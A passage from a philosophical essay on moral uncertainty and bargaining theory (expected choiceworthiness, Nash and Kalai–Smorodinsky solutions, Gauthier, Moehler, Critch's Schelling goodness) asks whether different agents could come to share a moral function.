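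If there is such a scale, two theories can rank every option identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose Sophie used to think her friends' welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She may have concluded that her friends matter less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as she always thought her friends did. Both views are utilitarian and recommend the same acts, but the second has higher stakes, so it counts for more when she weighs it against a rival theory. Two agents could each give utilitarianism a credence of 20% and still act differently because they had different versions in mind.

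High stakes can also make agents with different credences act alike. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that if humanity has a one in ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammal species, we should expect at least 10 trillion future people. An agent might have 1% credence in total utilitarianism and 99% in a view that counts only the roughly 7 billion people alive at the time of writing. If a present person has the same value on both views, the agent should give future people a total weight of 100 billion, about 14 times the weight of everyone alive. This agent and a convinced total utilitarian would make most of the same decisions about the long-term future.

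Some philosophers think it absurd that a theory one hardly believes should have so much influence over what one ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that we accept this kind of influence from unlikely factual possibilities. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and it was right to take this very seriously even if it was unlikely. But which moral theory dominates depends entirely on the exchange rate between the theories' units of value. If we assume that total and average utilitarianism agree about the value of a benefit in a world with one person, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population. Average utilitarianism dominates if we instead assume that they agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

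### A parliament of theories

Another approach is to imagine delegates of each theory negotiating in a parliament. In *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and one does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom, who suggested the idea, added that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would pick the winner, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Otherwise the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others.

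The parliamentary model is more a metaphor than a complete method. The LessWrong forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* lists questions that the model's supporters had left open, such as how to stop delegates from blackmailing each other and who sets the agenda. Two agents with the same credences could therefore run the parliament differently and reach different decisions.

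Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by replacing the voting with the Nash bargaining solution, which favours options that give every party a reasonable gain over what it would get without a deal. They give more weight to more probable theories. The units of each theory drop out of the calculation, so the method needs no exchange rate between them. But it does need a disagreement point, the outcome if the theories fail to reach a deal, and it isn't clear what that would be, because theories don't really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several answers, including the worst result for every theory at once and a lottery between the theories' favourite options. The choice among these can change what an agent ought to do.

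The approach also gives different answers depending on how we divide up a decision. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the choice about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing does. If she considers the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and spend the money on preventing extinction, because she then follows each theory on the choice that matters more according to that theory. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, provided the two choices are independent according to each theory.

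Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider people who want to divide a donation between fighting poverty and helping animals because they are unsure which matters more. Bargaining supports splitting the donation, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum just as highly, which would satisfy few of these people. Bargaining does offer some protection against letting tiny credences determine what someone should do. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing might still have to devote their life to them under expected choiceworthiness. Bargaining is less likely to require this, but it still could.

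In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published paper (2024) leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses the spread of each theory's scores to set the exchange rate. The two approaches share many advantages, so the case for bargaining is weaker than supporters of the parliament might have hoped.

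*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* answers some of these worries by imagining a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and may spend it freely or make deals. Suppose Jane is evenly split between wanting more people to exist and wanting fewer. Without a deal, one representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Both would rather fund malaria nets, so they agree to do that. If representatives reach no deal, each spends its own share, which gives the market a natural disagreement point.

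The same paper proposes that Jenny should consider whatever plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should. This is sensible advice for humans, but it makes the answer depend on the agent's abilities. A mind that could settle on a plan for the next thousand years would face a different bargaining problem and might reach a different answer from a human with the same credences.

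### Whether agents would come to share credences

All the methods so far take an agent's credences as given. The best-known argument that rational agents should end up with the same credences is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same prior (their credences before seeing any evidence), update by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of their resulting credences in some claim, those credences must be equal, even if they haven't told each other their evidence.

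Suppose two doctors start out 50% confident that a patient is ill, and each runs an independent test. The first doctor gets a result that is three times as likely if the patient is ill, and becomes 75% confident. The second gets a result that is nine times as likely if the patient is healthy, and becomes 10% confident. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds of illness are 3 to 9, so both should move to 25%.

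This reasoning fails if the doctors started from different priors, because each may then attribute their disagreement to the other's prior instead of to evidence. The same applies to moral theories. Suppose Omar starts with a credence of 0.6 in T1 and another councillor, Noor, with 0.1. Both hear an argument that they agree is three times as likely to seem convincing if T1 is true as if it is false. Omar's credence rises to about 0.82 and Noor's to 0.25. Telling each other these numbers, however often, gives neither a reason to change them. Both favoured the clinic at first, but Omar should now favour the hospital, which is worth 8.2 to him against 6.5 for the clinic. Noor should still favour the clinic, which is worth 8.25 to her against 2.5 for the hospital.

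Enough shared evidence would outweigh their priors, unless one of them had started with a credence of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. But they would also have to agree on what counts as evidence. Many people feel that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Someone who trusts such feelings will count this one as evidence against utilitarianism, because they think it would be much less likely if utilitarianism were true. Someone who thinks evolution would have produced the feeling either way will count it as little or no evidence. An alien with no such feelings would have a different starting point from both.

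Perhaps Omar and Noor should both trust their priors less once they learn that those priors came from accidents of upbringing or biology, but this doesn't tell them what to believe instead. They could meet halfway, but the halfway point depends on whom they include, and the range of possible minds has no obvious middle.

### Aiming at the good, whatever it is

Agents with different credences might still share a goal. Omar and Noor could both want the town to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Their dispute about T1 would then be like one between two doctors who want the same patient to recover but disagree about the drug.

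A shared target gives Omar and Lena reasons to cooperate now. If Omar, with his original credence of 0.6, could find out which theory is true before choosing between the hospital and the clinic, he would expect to score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 instead of 7.2. Lena, who would otherwise vote the other way, would expect 9.9 instead of 9. Both have a reason to fund moral research and to delay draining the wetland until the research is done, though Omar's is stronger. Agents who share this aim might agree to keep options open long before they agree on a moral function.

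Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, think there is something wrong with wanting to do what is right as such. They say a good person cares about suffering, honesty and their friends, and someone who cares only about rightness makes a fetish of it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about rightness too. Someone who comes to believe that an act is wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong, which would be hard to explain if they didn't care about wrongness itself. Caring about rightness itself also gives Omar and Noor a common target, since without it, research into which theory is true would give them no reason to change how they act.

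A more serious objection is that anti-realists have no such target. If nothing is good independently of what anyone wants, "the good, whatever it is" may refer to nothing, leaving agents nothing to be jointly uncertain about. On views that treat moral judgements as attitudes such as approval, it isn't even clear what it would mean to have 60% credence in one. Attitudes can be strong or weak, but being mildly opposed to lying is different from being unsure whether lying is gravely wrong.

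Anti-realists can still aim at whatever they would value after reflection, and be uncertain what that is. But unless everyone's reflection leads to the same values, they are aiming at different things, just as two strangers who each ask a taxi driver to take them "home" are going to different places.

An agent unsure whether there are moral facts might act as if there were. Suppose Omar has 0.3 credence in T1, 0.2 in T2, and 0.5 in the view that nothing matters. That last view gives both options the same score, say 0, so the hospital scores 3 overall and the clinic still scores higher, at 3.6. But this reasoning works only if the alternative to moral facts is that nothing matters. If Omar thinks he would still have reason to pursue what he cares about without moral facts, that half of his credence will favour his own aims, just as Noor's will favour hers.

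### Uncertainty about the rule

Agents can also be unsure how to handle their moral uncertainty. With his original credences, Omar should choose the clinic if expected choiceworthiness is the right rule, and the hospital if the favourite-theory rule is right. If he is unsure which rule is right, he needs a further rule for weighing them, and he could be unsure about that rule too.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this regress is a real threat. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that they could be uncertain at every level at once. People also can't reason through many levels, since it's hard even to understand what uncertainty about the fourth level would involve. They sketch a procedure in which an agent moves up one level at a time until it reaches a rule it isn't uncertain about, and then follows that rule.

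This may tell one person what to do, but it doesn't make different people do the same thing. Omar and Lena might stop at different levels, with different rules. MacAskill and colleagues also admit that their procedure would give no answer to an agent who was uncertain at every level. They set this case aside because no human is like that, but a claim about all rational agents must also cover minds more capable of doubt than ours.

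They add that every theory of what to do under uncertainty must apply to some people who don't accept it. Even the advice to handle moral uncertainty however one sees fit applies to people who think one shouldn't. If there is a correct rule, agents who reject it are making a mistake, but they will go on maximising something else unless they can be convinced of their mistake.

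## The function that bargainers would maximise

Agents who never come to share a moral theory might still agree to maximise a compromise function. To define it, they have to decide how much each party's preferences count.

Suppose the paperclip and staple societies must choose one design for a joint factory. Design X makes only paperclips, Y makes only staples, and Z makes a good number of both. If the societies can't agree, they build nothing, which is worth 0 to each.

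| Design | Paperclip society | Staple society | Sum | Sum with staple utilities × 10 | Product | Product with staple utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 14 | 77 | 49 | 490 |

Z has the highest sum of the two utilities. Multiplying the staple society's utilities by ten changes none of its preferences, but Y then has the highest sum, by 100 to 77. Z has the highest product both before and after the change, because the change multiplies every product by ten.

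### Sums without weights

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favour sums. It assumes that every member of a group has preferences that fit expected utility theory, and that the group as a whole does too. It also assumes that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

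W(O) = a₁U₁(O) + a₂U₂(O) + … + c

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights, and the constant c does not affect any choice. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and no member opposes, all the weights can be positive.

A group that scored gambles by their expected product would break Harsanyi's rule about indifference. Suppose a fourth design is worth exactly 5 to each society. Both societies are indifferent between this design and a coin toss between X and Y, which gives each a 50% chance of 10. But the fourth design has a product of 25, while X and Y each have a product of 0, so the group would prefer the fourth design to the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond, however, objected to Harsanyi's assumptions. With equal weights, they make choosing X outright exactly as good as tossing a coin between X and Y, although only the coin toss gives both societies a chance.

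A related result doesn't assume that the group has preferences of its own. An outcome is efficient if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable combinations is also achievable, then every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities. This can fail without convexity. Suppose the societies can choose only X, Y or a poor joint design worth 4 to each, and can't toss coins. The poor design is efficient, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. With weights a and b, it scores 4(a + b), while the better of X and Y scores at least 5(a + b). Allowing coin tosses makes the set convex, and the poor design is then no longer efficient, because a coin toss between X and Y is worth 5 to each society.

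Neither result determines what the weights should be. If the paperclip society's utility has weight 1 and the staple society's has weight w, Z wins when w is between 3/7 and 7/3, X wins when w is lower, and Y wins when w is higher. All three designs are efficient, so two groups could accept both results and still choose differently. The societies could rescale their utilities so that each runs from 0 to 1, but then a society could sometimes get its favourite design by pretending that its second choice was worthless.

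### Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

The Nash bargaining solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral theories, is a way to choose a deal without setting weights first. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950. The parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that, when the achievable utilities form a convex set, only this solution meets four conditions. It doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's utility function, it is always efficient, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

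In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with monotonicity. Suppose the options improve so that, whatever the first party gets, the second could get at least as much as before, while the most the first could get stays the same. Monotonicity then requires that the second party end up no worse off. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

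Nash's solution violates monotonicity. Suppose two parties can get (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any mixture of these, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both choose (75, 75). If (100, 70) and its mixtures with the other outcomes then become available, the second party can get at least as much as before at every level of the first party's utility. Yet Nash's solution is now (100, 70), which gives the second party 5 less than before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives each party about 77.

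The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in turn violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ana and Ben can divide two dollars, which they lose if they disagree, and each cares only about their own money. Both solutions give them a dollar each. A new rule that limits Ben to at most one dollar removes only divisions that neither solution chose, so Nash's solution doesn't change. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each person could get, which is now two dollars for Ana and one for Ben, so she gets $1.33 and he gets 67 cents.

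If a shared moral function used Kalai–Smorodinsky, adding an option could change the ranking of the others, because scoring an outcome depends on the best outcome each party could have had. The Nash product needs only the disagreement point. It also supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, because the deal that maximises it also maximises a weighted sum in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain from that deal. In the factory example, both societies gain 7 from Z, so they get equal weights. If we multiply the staple society's utilities by ten, its gain becomes 70 and its weight falls to a tenth of the other's, which cancels the change of units. Bargainers could therefore use Nash's solution once to set the weights, then maximise the resulting sum from then on.

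In practice, nobody could calculate the Nash product for every decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an ideal that AI systems should approximate. The paper suggests that a system could simulate a negotiation when the stakes justify the effort and follow a simple rule when they don't.

### What power buys

The deal depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side could get without a deal. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the animal welfarists want to remove most of the suffering in them. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so if their chances are equal, each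 expects 50 without a deal. They might instead agree to keep the large, majestic animals and some of everything else, but remove most of the insects, which the ecologists care about least. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get a, the ecologists can get 100 − a²/100. If each side is equally likely to win, Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point moves to 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the solution gives them about 33 and 89. The first deal maximises a weighted sum in which a unit of the welfarists' utility counts for 1.2 times as much as a unit of the ecologists'. In the sum that the second deal maximises, it counts for only two-thirds as much, so the function has changed even though neither side's values have.

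Tomasik accepts that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, even though this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. A party can also gain leverage by having something to offer. Suppose the paperclip society is twice as powerful as the staple society and would therefore get two-thirds of all resources. If someone designs a staple that can hold a paperclip inside, the staple society can offer to make these in return for more than a third of the resources.

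It can also pay to threaten. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, give a formula for Nash's solution when two parties divide an amount V and value every unit of it equally:

first party's share = ½(V + d₁ − d₂)

If the two societies are dividing 100 tonnes of wire, and neither gets any without a deal, each gets 50 tonnes. Now suppose the paperclip society can burn 60 tonnes that the staple society already owns without losing anything itself, and will do so if the talks fail. The staple society's disagreement point falls to −60, and the paperclip society's share rises to ½(100 + 0 + 60) = 80 tonnes. If they can negotiate only over the original 100 tonnes, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the paperclip society about 62 tonnes, which is still more than the 50 it would get without the threat.

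Bargainers could exclude threats by defining the disagreement point as what each party would do if no deal were possible. The paperclip society would then have no reason to burn anything, and the split would return to 50–50. But the bargainers would have to judge what each party would otherwise have done, and an agent might pretend to enjoy burning wire, or even make itself enjoy it. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), instead starts the bargaining from a position that excludes whatever a party gained by making others worse off. This is attractive, but it seems to build a moral rule into the starting point.

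Some agents would reject a deal that others would welcome. If the ecologists and the welfarists each believed they had a 70% chance of winning, both would demand at least 70, but a deal that gives the welfarists 70 leaves only 51 for the ecologists. Tomasik also describes an agent that wants one enormous happy brain and thinks its value grows with the square of its size. This agent values half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything. It would reject an equal division but might still accept a larger share or a lottery.

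With three or more parties, a subgroup might do better by making its own deal and leaving the others out. Tomasik mentions three ways to extend the theory to larger groups when the parties can't transfer utility to each other, and each may lead to a different division. A function for all agents would have to cover this case.

### Looking for a common scale

The parties might avoid some of these problems if they could measure their utilities on one scale. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes such a scale for two parties. Each party's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that the party considers no better than that policy. The best compromise is the policy whose lower score, of the two parties' scores, is highest.

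Their example is the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus, who shared office in 59 BC and disagreed bitterly about policy. Suppose they are deciding how large a square plot of land to give each veteran, with sides of up to 200 metres. Caesar wants the plots as large as possible and Bibulus as small as possible. A side of 150 metres is at least as good as three-quarters of the options for Caesar, but only a quarter of them for Bibulus. The compromise is 100 metres, which is at least as good as half the options for each of them.

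Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure, the multimatum, that leads to this result even if the Senate knows nothing about what the consuls want. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus may choose one of them or reply with a set of his own that is at least as large, in which case Caesar must choose from that set. If Caesar offers only sides from 150 to 200 metres, Bibulus can reply with 0 to 50, and Caesar's best choice is then 50. Caesar does best by offering 100 to 200, from which Bibulus chooses 100. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, rational players who follow this procedure reach a best compromise, and that they could reach every best compromise this way.

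Because the scale uses the range of possible policies instead of a disagreement point, threats to walk out don't affect it. But someone has to decide how to measure the range. If the Senate described the plots by area instead, they would range from 0 to 4 hectares, and the compromise would be 2 hectares, or a side of about 141 metres. That is twice the area of the earlier compromise, though the consuls want the same things as before. Variance methods for comparing moral theories face the same problem, but here the parties also have opposed interests, which give them a reason to argue for different measures.

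Harsanyi looked for a common scale in preferences that everyone shares. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society. The observer has to compare, for example, being a musician who loves music with being a lawyer who loves law. Economists call the observer's preferences extended preferences because they are about whole lives, including the tastes of the person living them. If everyone had the same extended preferences, they would agree on the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's.

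Harsanyi and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought that everyone has the same fundamental preferences. Suppose Ana prefers a career in music and Ben prefers one in law. Something must have caused this difference, such as their genes or upbringing. We can add these causes to the description of the options, so that Ana and Ben both compare "music, for someone with Ana's upbringing" with "law, for someone with Ben's". Once the description includes every cause of difference, Ana and Ben should rank the options the same way.

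The philosopher John Broome replied that the cause of a preference is different from its object. Ana and Ben can agree that anyone with Ana's upbringing would prefer music. But when they compare the two lives, Ana may still prefer the musician's and Ben the lawyer's, because Ana's upbringing still influences Ana's preferences even after it has become part of the description. Hare's critics make a similar point using heroin addiction. Broome's reply seems right, and the problem it raises is even harder to avoid for agents in general. A paperclip maximiser could understand exactly why humans love music and still rank every human life below one spent making paperclips.

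### Why anyone would keep the deal

Even if the societies agree on a function, each may be tempted to cheat. Suppose they have promised to send wire to each other. Each gets 2 if both send it and 1 if neither does. If only one sends it, the sender gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each society does better by keeping its wire, whatever the other does, but both do better if both send it than if neither does.

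In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that a rational agent would become a constrained maximiser. Such an agent does its part in the deal that rational bargainers would have made, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. A straightforward maximiser breaks the deal whenever it would gain by doing so. Gauthier argues that agents who can recognise each other's dispositions will cooperate with constrained maximisers but not with straightforward ones.

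As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, this works only if agents recognise each other's dispositions well enough and enough of them are constrained maximisers. Suppose half of all societies are constrained maximisers, two of them recognise each other 80% of the time, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average a payoff of 1.3 per meeting, compared with 1.2 for straightforward maximisers. If only 10% of societies are constrained maximisers, they do worse than straightforward maximisers, averaging 0.9 compared with 1.04. They also do worse if they make up half of all societies but recognise each other only 60% of the time and are fooled 40% of the time, averaging 1.1 compared with 1.4.

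Gauthier believed that people are reasonably good at reading each other and that many of them are fairly just. Sugden thinks the argument is somewhat strained here, because it combines a theory of perfectly rational agents with speculation about real people. Gauthier's advice may be good for humans but bad for aliens who can't read each other. An agent that lets others inspect its goals, as Bostrom imagined, might meet Gauthier's conditions more easily. Agents who never meet can't be sure of getting any such signal, so evidential cooperation, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what others choose, needs a different argument.

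Sugden's main criticism is that Gauthier limits constrained maximisation to cases where agents are tempted to cheat. Suppose a footballer is about to pass to a teammate, who must run to meet the ball, and they have no time to communicate. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently. Obviously both should choose right. But each has a reason to choose right only if the other is going to choose right. If each expects the other to choose left, each does best by choosing left.

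The footballers already want exactly the same thing, so a shared utility function doesn't solve their problem. Gauthier adds a principle that players should choose the outcome that is best for all of them, and thinks this fits the ordinary theory of individual choice. Sugden disagrees, because in that theory each player asks "What should I do, given what I expect of you?", while the footballers need to ask "What should we do?" In Sugden's view, constrained maximisation already treats an individual's action as part of a joint plan, and it should apply to the footballers too. If Sugden is right, agents who agree on a moral function must also learn to choose as a group. Otherwise they could all maximise the same function and still end up with a worse outcome than they could have had.

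### Whether reason picks out one deal

Sugden assumes for the sake of argument that a theory of rational bargaining can always identify one joint plan. In *Minimal Morality* (2018), the philosopher Michael Moehler tries to justify by prudence alone a single principle for people who disagree deeply about morality and would otherwise fight. Each party must let its opponents start from a minimum standard of living, if there are enough resources for everyone to have one, and anything beyond that depends on bargaining power. Moehler argues that this is the only rational principle for prudent agents who strongly prefer peace.

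Messina and Wiens test this claim with a model in which Rowan and Collins face one conflict after another. Each follows a principle for dividing the goods, and they fight if their principles differ. At first the model allows only three principles: give Rowan everything, give Collins everything, or divide the goods as Moehler says. Even then, if each always demands everything, neither can do better by changing alone. Messina and Wiens grant that prudent agents could plausibly rule out this outcome, which leaves Moehler's principle.

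But Rowan and Collins might also follow simpler principles, such as always giving Rowan three-eighths and Collins five-eighths. If that gives both of them more than they would get by fighting, neither has a reason to depart from it unilaterally. The same is true of infinitely many other splits. Even if Rowan's greater power would have earned him three-quarters under Nash's solution, he does best by accepting three-eighths if he expects Collins to insist on it. Their relative power might help them settle on one split if it is common knowledge and stands out to them, but rationality doesn't require them to choose that split.

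Messina and Wiens also reject the weaker claim that prudent agents would prefer Moehler's principle to Nash's solution. Moehler argues that people who can't meet their basic needs will turn to violence, so the strong have a reason to guarantee everyone a minimum. Suppose Rowan and Collins are dividing 100 units and each needs 40 to live decently. If they fight, Rowan gets 50 and Collins gets 10. Nash's solution gives Rowan 70 and Collins 30, which is less than Collins needs. Moehler's principle first gives Collins the 30 units that separate 10 from the minimum, then divides the remaining 70 as though Collins could get 40 by fighting. Collins ends up with 60 and Rowan with 40. But Rowan could have had 50 by fighting, so he has no prudent reason to accept Moehler's principle, even if he believes Collins will fight for it.

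Messina and Wiens prove that, in their model, the stronger party would rather fight than follow Moehler's principle whenever Nash's solution leaves the weaker party below the minimum. If Nash's solution already gives the weaker party at least the minimum, that party has no reason to threaten violence. They accept that Moehler could defend the principle by adding a premise about fairness or basic human needs. Such a premise might appeal to most people, but a paperclip maximiser could reject it without being imprudent.

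### Which compromises people find fair

If reason doesn't select one deal, people might still find some deals fairer than others. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the outcome with the largest sum or the one with the largest Nash product. Participants imagined a local health department considering three proposals that would affect three equally sized groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives or reduce the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

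In one case, the first proposal saves the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each group $51. The second proposal has the largest sum, at $203 against $153 for the third. The third has the largest product, at 132,651 against 10,201 for the second. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 cases from the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. The sum and the product gave different answers in 162 of them, and the main experiment used 18 of these.

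The researchers tested four versions of the survey, with 102 people each. Among people who saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers (54%) in cases where the two rules disagreed matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. The rest chose the proposal that neither rule favoured. Other participants saw a chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. This might have pushed them towards the sum, but 76% of their answers matched the product and only 12% the sum. With a three-dimensional chart, in which volume represented the product, 67% of answers matched the product and 18% the sum. People who saw both charts gave similar answers.

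The charts seem to have helped people understand the choices. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without a chart chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People with charts chose it between 64% and 76% of the time.

Many participants may simply have disliked inequality, since the third proposal in the example treats every group the same. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. At two sizes the rules always agreed, so a moderate dislike of inequality could also explain the participants' choices. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that does as much as possible for the worst-off group.

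These results don't show that people would accept the Nash product as a moral function. The question was about the best compromise, which someone might not consider the best outcome. All the participants lived in the United States and had passed a chart-reading test that about four in five applicants failed. More importantly, every group's benefits came in the same units, such as dollars or days, so participants never had to compare different kinds of benefit, such as paperclips and staples. The cases also involved no threats or differences in power between groups.

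*How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions* did vary the parties' power. In it, 887 people judged the morally best way to divide a fixed amount between others. When the parties were negotiating, participants overwhelmingly favoured giving more to the side with more bargaining power. In a closely matched case where the money was a donation, they favoured either equal shares or a larger share for the weaker side. People may therefore accept a division weighted by power as the fair result of a negotiation but reject it as an account of who ought to get what.

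## How a focal point could settle moral questions

Rowan and Collins could settle on any of infinitely many divisions, provided each expected the other to insist on the same one. Some moral answers might stand out to everyone, even agents who have little in common beyond intelligence, just as the main post office stood out to the three friends in San Antonio. Critch works this idea out in detail in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. Agents could reach the same verdicts this way without sharing a moral theory or making a deal.

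### The Schelling version of a question

Take a question Q with a fixed list of answers, and a population P. An ordinary survey would measure which answer members of P give most often. Critch's Schelling version of the question, written S(P,Q), is the question of what P's most common answer would be if someone asked each member separately, with little or no communication between them, and it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer.

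For example, the question "Is Asia big?" is slightly puzzling because it isn't clear what to compare Asia with. But people who had to match the answers of a large crowd would say yes without hesitation.

The Schelling version is partly circular, since each member's best answer depends on what the others will say. If everyone expected everyone else to say that Asia isn't big, each would do best to say so too. So the wish to match isn't enough to pick out an answer. Something about Q has to make one answer more likely from the start, and Critch calls this the base case. For people who have lost each other in Paris, the base case is the fame of the Eiffel Tower.

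The cosmic version, C(Q), is the Schelling version for a population G of all plausible intelligent civilisations:

C(Q) = S(G,Q)

The members of G share no history, landmarks or language, so they can use only very general knowledge, such as what any civilisation needs to survive and grow. Critch mostly considers questions with two possible answers, such as "Is lying good or bad?", and treats the answers as pro tanto. Calling lying bad means that lying counts against a plan that involves it, though the plan may still be worth carrying out. Critch doesn't define "good", and relies only on the observation that calling a behaviour good tends to encourage it and calling it bad tends to discourage it.

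The Schelling answer is whichever answer more than half of the population would give, even if the majority is only 50.1%. Critch thinks exact ties are very rare, so someone who sees good arguments on both sides should conclude that they don't know the answer, not that no answer exists.

### How confidence and participation feed each other

Critch thinks four things help a group find a focal point. The members need a shared background that makes the same options look obvious. They need to think about each other's thinking, so that each asks what "we" should pick rather than what "I" should pick. They also have to intend to match each other's choices. Then, once everyone can see that one option is slightly more likely to be chosen than the rest, they all have a reason to choose it, which makes it much more likely. The fourth is a large number of potential participants.

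To show why having more people helps, Critch adds ten randomly chosen people to the two who are separated in Paris. Everyone now tries to go where the largest group will be. Most readers will probably feel more confident about the Eiffel Tower with twelve people than with two, and a calculation supports this. If each person independently has a 0.6 chance of choosing the tower and a 0.4 chance of choosing Notre-Dame, the majority will be at the tower about 75% of the time with 11 people and about 98% of the time with 101.

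Critch's "Schelling participation effect" goes further. Walking across Paris is tiring, and people won't do it unless they are fairly confident of success. Suppose 11 people will set out if they are 60% confident, another 90 need to be 70% confident, and everyone else needs to be 95% confident. The first 11 go, which makes it 75% likely that most people will be at the tower. That is enough for the next 90, and with 101 people going, the chance rises to 98%, so everyone else goes too. Each person can work this out in advance, without watching anyone else. But if even the boldest people needed to be 65% confident, nobody would leave, so Critch claims the effect only where people start out with enough confidence.

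In the moral version, respondents spend time thinking instead of walking. Critch imagines someone who works out how 10% of respondents would reason about stealing and finds that 90% of them would answer "bad". This person may expect others to notice the same thing and stop thinking there, which makes "bad" a safer guess for everyone.

Critch describes the whole process as a way of removing noise, because a very diverse population should dilute the accidental features of any one culture or biology. But adding respondents only makes it clearer which way a population leans, without making it any more likely to lean towards the truth. Suppose there is a morally right answer, and each respondent independently has a 0.6 chance of giving it. The majority of 101 respondents is then right about 98% of the time. If each respondent's chance is 0.4, the majority is wrong just as often.

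The calculation also assumes that respondents make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a common bias affects half of all moral questions, so that each respondent has a 0.4 chance of being right on those questions and a 0.8 chance on the others. A single respondent is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 respondents is almost always right on the unaffected questions but right only 2% of the time on the affected ones. Overall, the majority is right about 51% of the time, which makes it less reliable than a single respondent. Natural selection might well produce such a bias, for example by leading most species to favour their own kin.

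The wish to match other people's answers doesn't add any evidence about morality either. If 60% of respondents lean towards "bad" and every respondent knows this, all of them may answer "bad", but their unanimity is no more evidence about morality than the original 60% was. Critch doesn't claim otherwise, and presents Schelling answers as facts about what a population would say.

### Is stealing good or bad?

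Critch's main example is stealing, defined broadly enough to apply to cells, companies and civilisations. Stealing here means violating, without permission, the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. This excludes stable predation and parasitism, because the creatures involved can anticipate them. The argument has five steps.

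1. It is easy to make a case for a norm against stealing. Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay stable. Even a bacterium has to keep its chemical pathways from interfering with each other too much, and computer programs crash if they overwrite each other's memory. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore probably develop some norm of this kind.
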